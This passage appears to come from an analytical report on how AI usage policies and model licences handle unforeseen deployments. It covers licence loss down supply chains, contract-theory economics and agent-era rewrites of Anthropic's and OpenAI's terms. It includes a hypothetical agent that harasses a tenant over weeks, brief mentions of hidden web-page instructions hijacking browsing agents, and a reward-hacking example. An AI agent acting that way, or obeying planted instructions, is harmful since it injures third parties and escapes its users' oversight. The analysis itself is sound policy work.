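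Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its rules on human review also counts against the prediction, drawn from the research on learning, that developers would leave such rules mostly unchanged. It replaced seven broad high-risk categories with eleven defined areas, added six categories of physical action, and removed automatically published news and media content from the list. Customer complaints may provide some of the feedback that monitoring doesn't.

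A clause in OpenAI's terms looks more like one that outlived its purpose. According to Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's Service Terms state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Davidson and colleagues find the clause somewhat at odds with the launch. However, OpenAI may have kept the clause on purpose, since it can offer health information without offering a diagnosis, and the clause makes users responsible for complying with medical law. Davidson and colleagues raise a similar point about Anthropic, which launched Claude for Healthcare that month while classing healthcare as high-risk. That example is weaker because Anthropic's policy allows medical uses if a qualified person reviews the output.

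To find out how common sticky clauses are, someone would have to compare successive versions of many usage policies sentence by sentence. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for privacy policies in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, using 74 versions from AI providers in five countries, up to August 2025. A program paired each sentence that had changed or disappeared with the most similar sentence in the next version. It counted the sentence as modified if the two were more than half alike and as deleted otherwise, and it counted the leftover new sentences as additions. It found 3,463 edits, most of them additions, the same tendency that Kastner noted in deal lawyers.

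Tao and colleagues also found signs that providers copy and then modify one another's clauses, but they excluded usage policies from the study, and these may well develop differently. Anthropic had 13 versions of its privacy policy between February 2023 and May 2025, while Rijo lists only three versions of its usage policy from the same period. Product launches and regulators prompted many of the changes to privacy policies, but few regulators tell a company what its usage policy must contain.

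*Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, found that 88.3% of the policies made with the online generator PrivacyBee contained the same paragraph on users' rights. If the generator's owner doesn't update that paragraph, all those websites keep the old version. AI usage policies have no such generator, but model licences play a fairly similar role.

### Responsible-AI licences as templates

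A developer who releases a model can adopt an existing licence just by naming it. Most do this on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by labelling the model's page with the licence. Permissive open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use as long as copies keep the licence text and copyright notices. In 2018 researchers proposed Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which add behavioural-use clauses that restrict how a model may be used.

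A RAIL otherwise lets people use, change and share the model much as an open-source licence does. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the research collaboration BigScience, forbids using it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person will commit a crime. Licences of this kind usually contain a flow-down, a duty to pass contract terms on to the next party in a supply chain, because the restrictions would soon disappear if they bound only the first person to download the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms even if the application's own code has a different licence.

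*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) examined 174,163 model repositories that had a licence on Hugging Face in January 2024. Apache was the most common licence at 38.1%, followed by RAILs at 24.0% and MIT at 17.5%. RAILs had grown from 209 repositories in September 2022 to 41,700, and another 3,566 repositories used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts uses. Ranked by downloads, however, RAILs came only fourth.

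Much of the growth probably came from people adapting a model and keeping its licence. McDuff and colleagues found RAILs most often on text-to-image models, because Stable Diffusion, a popular model of that type, used one. The share seems to have stopped growing since. In the 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues, with data up to April of that year, machine-learning licences accounted for about 115,000 of the licence labels on models, or 19.0%. This is no higher than the earlier share, though the two studies used different counting methods.

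McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types to see which recur. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause prohibited a use, some with caveats. But the licences differed, and Falcon's list of restrictions was shorter than Llama 2's or BLOOM's. McDuff and colleagues argued for standardisation so that the variety would not confuse users, with room for customised restrictions in fields such as medicine.

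The researchers interviewed four developers who had released models or software under these licences. Four people are too few to represent the field, but their reasons for keeping existing terms resemble those of the lawyers who kept old bond clauses. One had no legal expertise and lacked the resources to write a licence. Another left an existing licence unchanged because users would struggle to tell it from a modified version.

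A general list may leave out the main danger of a specialised model. A roboticist among the four needed a clause against physical harm to people or property, which the other licences did not have. McDuff and colleagues give the example of a translation system that makes many errors, which is harmless for recreation but dangerous for medical or legal documents. They argue that licences can make such distinctions and that legislation can't easily do so. But someone has to write the distinctions into the licence, and a developer who adopts a standard list hasn't done that.

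A general list can also contain clauses whose meaning changes with the model. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives surveillance and medical decision-making as examples of uses that machine-learning licences prohibit. It also discusses StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. If someone uses a code model to write software for a surveillance camera, it is unclear whether they are using the model for surveillance or only for programming. A surveillance ban that makes sense for a model that analyses footage may fit a code model badly.

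### From base model to application

Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids using them for sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a model, or a version derived from it, to include a copy of the licence. But a developer might fine-tune Gemma (train it further on extra data) and label the result "MIT". If a small company relies on that label and builds an erotic chatbot, it may have broken Google's terms without ever seeing them.

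Relabelling of this kind is common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in about 48,000 (14.98%) of the 320,065 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. The changes were mostly from the licences of Gemma, Llama and the RAIL family toward permissive or open-source ones. Models under the Gemma licence switched most often to Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

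A derived model's card is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Warnings about out-of-scope uses in the parent's card can easily disappear when a derived model is made.

Models often have no licence label to follow. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports 188,976 models without licence information and 128,157 with it. Only 64,669 pairs of parent and derived models had declared licences, and the number rose to 141,669 when a program predicted the missing licences. A study that relies on declared licences may therefore miss more than half of these pairs.

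Usage terms are harder still to pass on in merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents and should satisfy all of their licences. If one parent is under the Gemma licence and another under a RAIL, the merged model inherits two overlapping lists of forbidden uses and two duties to pass them on. Neither study measures how often developers meet all of these terms. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their family trees, and the fingerprinting study kept only one main parent for each model.

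The biggest loss of terms comes when someone builds a model into an application. A 2025 study by Jewitt and colleagues matched popular models with the 136,375 projects that used them on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. A program read each project's code to confirm that it loaded the model. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% conflicted with the model's licence. In 84.9% of those conflicts, a project under a permissive licence used a model under a machine-learning licence. The researchers' software could recommend a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most came from poor choices of licence rather than from terms that nobody could satisfy.

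The 35.5% figure depends on the researchers' rules, which include the duty to pass on use restrictions. The rate fell to 3.2% when they applied a European Commission compatibility tool, which misses many of the terms specific to machine learning. Some of the conflicts may also not be breaches, because a project that contains only an instruction to download a model has arguably not passed the model on, so the duty may not apply. Either way, a person who installs the project sees a permissive licence and no restrictions.

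Jewitt and colleagues' July 2026 study extended the analysis to 232,270 chains running from a training dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the rest, 37.5% dropped at least one type of licence. Machine-learning licences were kept at 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but at only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence label.

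Copyleft licences, which require derived works to carry the same licence, show the opposite pattern. They survived 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model and 39.0% from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues explain that copyleft comes from software, where programmers have had tools for checking it for decades, while no comparable tool checks for a ban on surveillance. Restrictions seem to last longest among people who already know that kind of licence. The sample is not typical of Hugging Face, since it includes only the roughly 7% of models that declare their training data, and it favours popular ones.

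Permissive licences appear to do much better, with 95.1% surviving the whole chain, but that figure measures only labels. Even a permissive licence requires people to keep its text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of models with a permissive label did not include the licence text. Among applications that used models with complete notices, only 5.75% kept those notices. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete licence files of their own, so the programmers evidently knew how to document a licence but did not do it for the models they used. This suggests that use restrictions are lost as part of a wider habit of ignoring a model's paperwork, and not necessarily because people reject them.

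Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 study includes a preliminary finding that 81.5% of GitHub projects that call a company's model over the internet also have permissive licences, but these licences cover only the projects' own code. Anyone who runs such a project with their own account has to accept the provider's terms, including its usage policy, so the policy applies even if the project never mentions it. Like the traveller in the chatbot example, people who use the project through its developer's account are subject to the policy only through the deployer.

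## Why no usage policy can list every deployment

Even if every licence and usage policy reached every deployer intact, the text would still not cover some uses. Economists who study incomplete contracts have several explanations for this, few of which involve careless drafting.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, calls a contract complete if it provides explicitly for every possible condition. A contract that requires only that a photographer take wedding pictures on 14 March is incomplete because it lists no conditions, but it has no gap, since the photographer must turn up whatever happens. A contract that requires video if the day is sunny and still photographs if it rains does have a gap, because it implies nothing about a cloudy day.

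Taken literally, most lists of forbidden uses permit whatever they leave out. Such a list may therefore permit a use of a warehouse robot that its drafters never considered, even though nobody decided to allow it. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) describe two ways a contract can be incomplete. It leaves discretion when it does not specify behaviour in enough detail, and it is rigid when its obligations do not adjust enough to circumstances. A policy that never mentions robots leaves the deployer discretion. A rule that requires an AI notice at the start of each session is rigid if it applies to a robot that runs for months without anything resembling a session.

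### Three sources of gaps

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, finds three main explanations in the literature for why contracts are incomplete. The parties may not foresee a situation or be able to describe it, describing it may cost too much, or a court may be unable to check the facts.

A contract that looks complete can still depend on things its drafters did not foresee. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which the parties would not want to apply if a hurricane destroyed the crop. How much drafters foresee depends partly on effort, and Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, treats thinking about contingencies as a cost like any other. A developer could find more unusual uses by consulting more roboticists,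 doctors and bankers, but at some point another meeting would probably reveal too little to justify holding it.

A developer may also foresee a use but leave it out because a clause covering it would take too much effort to write or read. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the effort of reading a clause matters as much as the effort of writing it. Reading effort is especially important for standard terms, which the developer writes once but every careful customer has to read.

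Rules that require human review are hard to enforce because a log can show only that someone clicked "approve", and a court cannot check whether that person reviewed anything. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a contract writer who pays for drafting at the start and later for creating the evidence that would prove a breach. A developer could require reviewers to write down their reasons, but then the deployer would pay for the writing and someone would have to read it.

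Some gaps are deliberate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties to a contract may postpone a decision until they know more, or expect a court with better information to fill the gap. One party may also know about a situation the contract leaves out and keep quiet, because raising it would reveal something that hurts its position. For example, a deployer with an unusual plan might not ask the developer for a clause covering it, for fear that the developer would ban it.

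### What a clause costs and what it saves

The cost explanation is the easiest to quantify. Battigalli and Maggi derive contract incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. Shavell (2006), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, similarly assigns each contingency a probability and each contract term a fixed cost. Writing a new clause, like revising a flawed one, is worthwhile only if the chance that the situation arises, multiplied by the loss the clause would avoid, exceeds the cost of writing it.

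Suppose a developer is considering three deployments, with these invented figures:

| Deployment | Chance in a year | Loss a clause would avoid | Expected loss | Cost of the clause | Is it worth writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers medical questions | 30% | 100 | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Tool that screens tenants | 1% | 500 | 5 | 5 | Breaks even |
| Warehouse robot | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | 5 | No |

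If the developer writes only the medical clause, it spends 5 and leaves an expected loss of 7, for a total of 12. Writing all three clauses would cost 15, so the better policy omits the deployment that would do the most damage. Reading costs strengthen the case for a short policy. If 1,000 customers each spend the equivalent of 0.01 reading a new clause, its full cost rises from 5 to 15. The medical clause is still worthwhile, but the tenant clause no longer breaks even.

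Now suppose robots become cheaper and the chance of a warehouse deployment rises to 10%. The expected loss from that deployment goes from 2 to 200, and the total cost of the unchanged policy is 210. Adding a robot clause for 5 would reduce the total to 15, so leaving it out costs the parties 195 in the first year alone. The original decision was correct and the text has not changed, so someone has to track the probability to know that the policy needs revising. A developer that bears only a tenth of the loss has less reason to do that, because it would gain 15 from the clause instead of 195.

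A developer can also choose when to write a clause. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) uses the example of an airport guard who should check a passenger's passport if the passenger has a moustache and search the passenger's bag if it is red. A clause that describes both the condition and the action costs more to write than one that describes only the action. An empty clause, which leaves the guard free to choose, costs nothing. The paper compares three strategies. The parties can write the conditional clause at the start, write a plain instruction and amend it whenever circumstances change, or write a plain instruction and replace it with the conditional clause the first time they need one. Battigalli and Maggi call the last strategy enrichment.

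Enrichment can cost less than either a conditional clause or repeated amendment. Suppose it costs 5 to describe a condition and 5 to describe an action. Normal circumstances have a 95% chance of continuing into the next year, unusual ones have a 50% chance, and a cost next year counts for 90% of the same cost today. Under the formulas in the 2008 article, the conditional clause costs 10 at the start, repeated amendment costs about 8.8 in expectation, and enrichment costs about 8.1. Battigalli and Maggi point to American natural gas contracts that gained conditional clauses over the years. Anthropic's annual revisions, which add examples and conditions to existing rules, look similar.

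But in their model, the parties see what has happened before they write that year's contract. An AI developer often learns about a new deployment only after it has started, and perhaps only after someone has complained. Waiting is therefore riskier for a usage policy than in the model.

Describing combinations of features is harder still. In the airport example, each condition calls for its own action, whatever else is true of the passenger, so 20 conditions need 20 clauses. If the right action depends on the whole combination, 20 yes-or-no conditions give 1,048,576 cases to cover. Battigalli and Maggi show that when the parties have to describe each combination separately, amending the contract as they go is usually cheaper than writing everything in advance. Real usage policies fall somewhere in between. A toy robot that reminds children to take their medicine involves minors, health and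 a moving machine, which Anthropic's policy covers in separate places. Applying all those rules at once might not give a sensible result.

### Rules and standards

A drafter who can't list every case can use broader words. Lawyers distinguish rules, which attach a result to particular facts ("no automated creation of accounts"), from standards, which state an aim and leave someone to judge whether a case meets it ("no serious harm").

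A customer or a program can check a rule quickly, but in new situations the rule can forbid harmless uses and allow harmful ones. Read by itself, the ban on automated account creation would stop a blind user from asking an agent to fill in one sign-up form. It would not stop an agent from taking over thousands of abandoned accounts, because that agent would not be creating any. A standard such as "no serious harm" gives sensible results in both cases, but the deployer has to guess what counts as serious and may not find out until after it has built the product.

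Whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule takes 5 units of work to write and none to apply, while a standard takes 2 to write and 1 each time someone has to judge a case. The standard takes less work for up to two cases, the two are equal at three, and the rule takes less after that. A standard is therefore better for rare uses, but a use that quickly becomes common, as the warehouse robot did in the example above, should get its own rule.

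Broad wording works better when someone can interpret it sensibly. Shavell's example is a homeowner who orders an oak floor without qualification. About 3% of the time she would prefer another hardwood, for instance if a shortage delayed the oak by six months, but listing the exceptions would be tedious. If courts fill in what most people who write such a contract would want, the parties can write less and still get roughly the right result. Some customers do insist on oak, so Shavell suggests an "I really mean it" option that tells the court to enforce a term exactly as written.

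In Shavell's model, the interpreter aims for the parties' joint benefit. He cautions that the model is stylised and is not an endorsement of activist courts. With AI usage terms, the first interpreter is normally the developer, which has its own reputation, costs and legal exposure. A standard in a usage policy therefore leaves decisions to the developer's later judgment instead of settling them during drafting.

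### Who decides when the text runs out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Owning an asset means holding its residual rights. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and later wants another print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Hart says the general question for any incomplete contract is who has the right to decide about "the missing things".

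A developer that offers its model through an API is in the printer's position because it holds the weights and controls the accounts. It can stop an unlisted use by interpreting an existing clause to cover it, changing the policy or ending the contract. A deployer that has downloaded the weights, however, can decide for itself whether to go ahead. The developer may still have rights under the licence, but to enforce them it has to find out about the use and then sue. Unlike with a printing press, any number of people can hold copies of the same weights, and each controls their own copy.

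Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a model by the economists Aghion and Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to impose a choice, from real authority, the capacity to do so. Anthropic may have the formal authority to stop a use on Amazon Bedrock, but it ordinarily can't see the traffic there and may never hear about that use, so the deployer has the real authority.

The deployer also holds residual rights over its own staff. Hart describes a similar problem in private prisons. He and two co-authors argued that the contracts, which cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, leave a lot open about the use of force and the quality of the guards. The company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. Similarly, a bank that must have a qualified person review its loan refusals can save money by having the reviewer handle more files an hour, if the policy sets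 no limit.

Control affects decisions long before anyone exercises it. Hart imagines a power plant built beside a coal mine under a long-term contract. Years later, the contract turns out to allow the mine to deliver coal with a lot of ash, which is cheap to dig but expensive to burn. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to coal with less ash, because buying coal elsewhere would cost the plant even more. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who expects it may buy the mine, or build at an equal distance from several mines and accept longer journeys for the coal.

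Deployers have similar options. A company can design its product to work with several models, even if the product would perform better tuned to one, or run a downloadable model on its own servers. It may also give up the novel deployment, and that loss would not appear in any record of enforcement. Hart and John Moore extended the theory to many assets and concluded that assets that depend on each other should have one owner. A robot and the model that steers it may be such a pair, but a company that pays for access to the model owns only the robot.

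Buying the asset also has a drawback. If the power plant buys the mine, the mine's manager needs permission to try a new idea and may lose some of the gain from it, so she has less reason to come up with one. Similarly, a developer that tried to approve every unlisted use in advance would prevent some harm, but deployers could have less reason to look for useful applications.

Gaps in mass-market terms may do more damage than the theory implies. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate at no cost once the situation is clear, so the result is still efficient and the damage is limited to poor investments made beforehand. But a small customer can't renegotiate a developer's standard terms, and the developer might reject a harmless use because examining it would cost more than the customer pays.

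### Shared norms and misspecified rewards

People manage with incomplete contracts largely because they share ideas about how to behave. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, use this to explain a problem in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives the system points for what it does, and the system learns to collect as many as it can. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

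Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such a reward is misspecified much as a contract is incomplete, and for similar reasons. Designers don't think of every side effect, can't practically engineer a reward for every circumstance, and don't know how to train a system to do some of the things they want. The two researchers conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it.

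One of their examples is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The robot earns points for carrying boxes and loses none for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would be embarrassed to break it. These expectations add an implied term to the contract.

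A fixed rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case hardly anyone would care about the vase. In another community, the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing down a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need a machine that can predict which actions the people around it would condemn. This differs from learning what one person prefers, because norms come from a group.

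Usage policies also rely on shared norms to cover what they leave out. Most companies know not to let a robot run over the staff, even without a clause forbidding it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe cultural norms as emerging from repeated interaction and discussion, so a new deployment may arrive before any norm exists. For example, a policy may have no clause on whether one company's purchasing agent should tell another company's sales agent that it is a machine, and people may not yet agree on the answer.

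The worker with the boxes also has a job and a reputation to lose, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it would be hard to apply such outside penalties to a machine. When an AI agent does something that no clause covers, any fine or lost contract falls on the deployer. Today's language models have learned far more about human norms than the box-carrying robot had, because they are trained on human writing, so they may avoid the vase without an instruction. But developers have also based training on their usage policies, as Meta did with Llama 2, so a use missing from the policy may also be missing from the training.

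Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about tasks that are hard to measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, if a developer enforces only the clauses it can check, the deployer might work hard on the filters and the AI notice and neglect the quality of human review.

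### The objection that unforeseen uses need not matter

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that fully rational parties should be able to deal with situations they cannot describe in advance. Economic models usually assume that the parties can estimate the probabilities of their future gains and losses. If so, a contract can refer only to those gains and losses, and the parties can fill in the physical details when they know them. Maskin and Tirole compare this to buying securities that pay out money in different circumstances and deciding later what to spend it on. Their result, known as the irrelevance theorem, is that under certain assumptions the parties do as well as if they had been able to describe every situation beforehand.

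The difficulty is getting each party to be honest about its gains. Applied to AI, Maskin's solution works roughly like this. A developer and a deployer sign a contract about a future use that neither can describe yet. When the use appears, the deployer announces how much it values the use, and the developer announces how much it will cost to support. The price rises with the announced value, so the deployer may be tempted to claim 50 when the true value is 80.

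The developer can challenge the claim. The deployer must then pay the developer a fine and either drop the use or pay a further 65 to go ahead. If the use were really worth 50, the deployer would drop it. Since it is worth 80, the deployer gains 15 by going ahead, which reveals that it lied. If the deployer drops the use, the challenge fails and the developer pays a fine twice as large. Both parties can work this out in advance, so the deployer tells the truth, the developer does not challenge, and nobody pays a fine. The same procedure keeps the developer honest about its costs.

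The larger fine has to go to an outsider, because the deployer would otherwise have a reason to make a valid challenge fail. But just before paying it, the two parties would prefer to cancel the contract and split the money. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin reports that in such models, these mechanisms achieve nothing when the parties can always renegotiate and the number of possible situations is vast. His answer is to replace the fine with a gamble, such as an equal chance of winning or losing a large sum. The gamble gives the other party nothing on average, but it still deters anyone who dislikes risk.

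Hart later admitted that he was not comfortable with the strong assumptions his side of the argument needed. He relied instead on the fact that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their article, he knew of no contract that used such a mechanism. He concluded that real parties are not fully rational. Maskin says that auctions and options often work on much the same logic, but concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs as his argument requires.

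Standard AI terms fail several of the theorem's conditions. The developer and the deployer would need to share beliefs about the chances of gains and losses from a use that neither has thought of. Both would also need to learn what happened afterwards, but a developer often can't see what its customers do. Maskin and Tirole conjecture, but do not prove, that their result would hold if one side had private information at that stage. A developer would also have to run the procedure of announcements, challenges and fines with thousands of customers, many of whom have never read the terms.

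Even where the conditions hold, the theorem deals only with situations the parties can't foresee or describe. Maskin sets aside the cost of writing clauses, and he accepts that facts a court can't check may still prevent the best result. The theorem also measures success by the welfare of the contracting parties. A warehouse worker injured by a robot is not one of them, so a contract could serve the developer and the deployer perfectly and still leave her worse off.

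The objection does explain why some parts of AI contracts cope well with novel uses. The cap on liability in Anthropic's commercial terms limits how much money one company can recover from the other without referring to any particular use, so it works the same way for a chatbot and a robot. A large customer could go further and negotiate a simple procedure for unlisted uses, with a duty to notify the developer, a deadline for the developer's answer and a formula for the price. The list of forbidden uses can't work like this because it has to settle which uses may go ahead.

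## What happens when rules written for chatbots meet agents and machines

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent sends the email, makes the payment or steers the machine itself. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) review how this change affects security. They note that an agent may open files, run code or move money before a human reviewer steps in, and that defences built for systems that only exchange text don't transfer cleanly to systems that act. Usage terms have a similar problem. Most of the conduct they forbid is just as wrong when an agent does it, but they are often written as if one person makes a request, gets one answer and has time to read it before anything happens.

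### One ban in four deployments

Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids customers to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". The same words appear in its June 2024 policy, published a few months before Anthropic released its first agent that could operate a computer. Suppose a property company uses Claude to collect overdue rent, and nobody there wants to harass anyone.

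At first the company only has a chatbot. A manager asks for a stern letter to a tenant who is two months behind on rent, and Claude drafts one within a minute. The manager is the user, and the use is her request and the draft, which fit on one page and contain everything needed to judge the letter. The model can refuse to write a threatening letter, a filter can block it, or the manager can throw it away.

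Next, the company gives an agent a browser and access to its mailbox, and the manager tells it to recover the rent. Over three weeks the agent emails the tenant repeatedly, finds out where she works, writes to her employer and posts a comment on her small business's page. The manager is still the user, but typed only one harmless sentence. The "use" that the policy governs could be that sentence, each message, or the whole three weeks. Each message on its own may fall short of harassment, and if the campaign as a whole is harassment, nobody can say which day it began.

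The manager could stop the agent only if she was watching or if it paused to ask. PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone* describes such a pause in Google's Chrome, whose agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or posting on social media. A similar checkpoint might make the manager's agent ask before commenting on the business page but not before sending any of the emails. PPC Land adds that Google did not explain in technical detail whether an attacker could get around the checkpoints.

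Attackers also make it harder to say who the user is. Web pages can contain instructions that an agent can read but a person can't see. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes the person who starts a task responsible for what the agent does during it. A newer copy of the page also warns that hidden instructions could trick the agent into actions such as sending the person's emails to an outside service. Whoever planted those instructions has, in a sense, submitted an input. Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" and prohibits this kind of manipulation, but the attacker may have no account and may never have agreed to anything, so in practice the responsibility stays with the person who started the task.

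A setting that controlled what a chatbot could read may not stop an agent from reaching the same service another way. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that an agent told to use Gmail in a live browser may do so even when the user has disconnected the Gmail app.

Now suppose the company divides the work among four agents, which separately handle emails, texts, phone calls and letters, and an outside collection agency runs a fifth on another developer's model. If each contacts the tenant three times a day, she hears from them 105 times a week, though each agent accounts for only 21. Anthropic also bans "coordinating" harassment, but nobody coordinated these contacts. If a supervising agent assigned the tasks, that agent submitted the inputs to the others, and a policy that binds people and companies can't bind an agent.

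The problem is also hard to detect. Baracaldo found that many safeguards, including the harm detectors in her survey, check a single prompt and its answer. The harassment here is visible only in the combined record of all five agents, which neither developer has. The property company could assemble that record if it kept logs and the collection agency shared its own.

Finally, the company has Claude steer a security robot in the tenant's building to deliver a notice to her. She doesn't open the door, so the robot waits in the corridor until evening and comes back the next day. The robot has written nothing, so a filter that looks for threatening language has nothing to check. The manager is at home, and the person best placed to stop the robot is a guard who can reach the off switch but has never seen the policy.

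The ban on harassment, read sensibly, covers all four cases. Anthropic's disclosure rule fits them less well. The June 2024 version applied to customer-facing chatbots, "including any external-facing or interactive AI agent", so it treated an agent as something people talk to. The current version requires a notice at the start of a chat session or in the product's interface. An email to the tenant's employer has neither, and the payroll clerk who receives it is not clearly a user.

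### How the providers rewrote their terms

Developers have changed much of this wording since 2024. The table compares Anthropic's June 2024 policy with its current one, and OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) with its *Usage policies* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow Anthropic's policy | "anyone who uses" its products and services | "anyone who submits inputs" to them |
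| Anthropic's heading on psychological harm | Do not create harmful "content" | Do not engage in harmful "conduct" |
| Anthropic's ban on fraud | "Generate content for" it | "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content for" it |
| Anthropic's ban on breaking into computers | Two clauses in the section on privacy | A section of its own |
| OpenAI's limits on high-stakes automation | "automated decisions" | "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" |

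A customer could have argued about whether the old fraud clause applied to an agent that runs a scam from start to finish, because such an agent does more than generate content. But the 2024 policy covered actions as well as content. It banned gaining unauthorised access to computers and creating accounts by automation, and those bans fitted agents reasonably well.

Anthropic launched computer use, which lets Claude operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, in October 2024, and the coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. In August 2025 it named both products when it explained a new usage policy section on attacks against computers and networks. The section took effect on 15 September, nearly eleven months after computer use launched.

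At the same time, Anthropic published a help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which gives examples of misuse such as flooding crisis helplines, reporting people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems and changing another person's account with stored passwords. Several of these are harmful mainly because of their scale. A single unfounded complaint is a nuisance, but an agent can file thousands. Anthropic says the examples are illustrative and that it will add more.

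The contract for individual customers also changed. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, define "Actions" as steps the service takes on the customer's behalf, based on the customer's inputs, and make the customer responsible for all of them. An action that follows a hidden instruction on a web page is not clearly based on the customer's inputs, so it may not fall under this definition.

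Those terms also stretch old wording about outputs to cover agents' actions, telling customers not to rely on "Outputs or Actions without independently confirming their accuracy". A customer can check an answer before relying on it, but can't confirm the accuracy of a payment that the agent has already made. If the payment was wrong, the terms limit what the customer can recover from Anthropic to the greater of the last six months' fees or $100.

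In the policy that took effect in November 2026, Anthropic makes users responsible for agents they "build or deploy", including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, concludes that "the agent did it by itself" is no excuse. The clause is practical because the people it names choose what the agent can reach. However, it doesn't divide the responsibility between them. If a software firm built the rent-collection agent and the property company ran it, both answer to Anthropic, and they have to settle how to divide it in their own contract. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, makes the similar point that human control of agents is only as strong as each operator's set-up.

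OpenAI updated its agent guidelines on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and complete tasks for a user. The guidelines prohibited automated decisions without human involvement in areas such as credit, housing and employment. They also prohibited automating investment transactions, so OpenAI was already considering some kinds of action.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents. It announced the wider rule on high-stakes actions on 21 October and put it into effect on 20 November. The changelog presents the rule as a clarification, but it probably changes some cases. An agent that submits a tenant's application for housing benefit does not decide whether she receives it, but a wrong entry could cost her the money. The old guidelines arguably did not cover that step, and the new policy requires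 human review of it. OpenAI does not specify whether the review must happen before the agent submits the form.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have a section on dots and other agentic features. Users are responsible for what a dot does and shares on their behalf, and must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This is a standard in the previous section's sense, so it can cover tasks nobody has thought of, but the user has to guess how much oversight is enough. Users must also monitor their accounts and report payment errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes some technical help for users, including custom rules they can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

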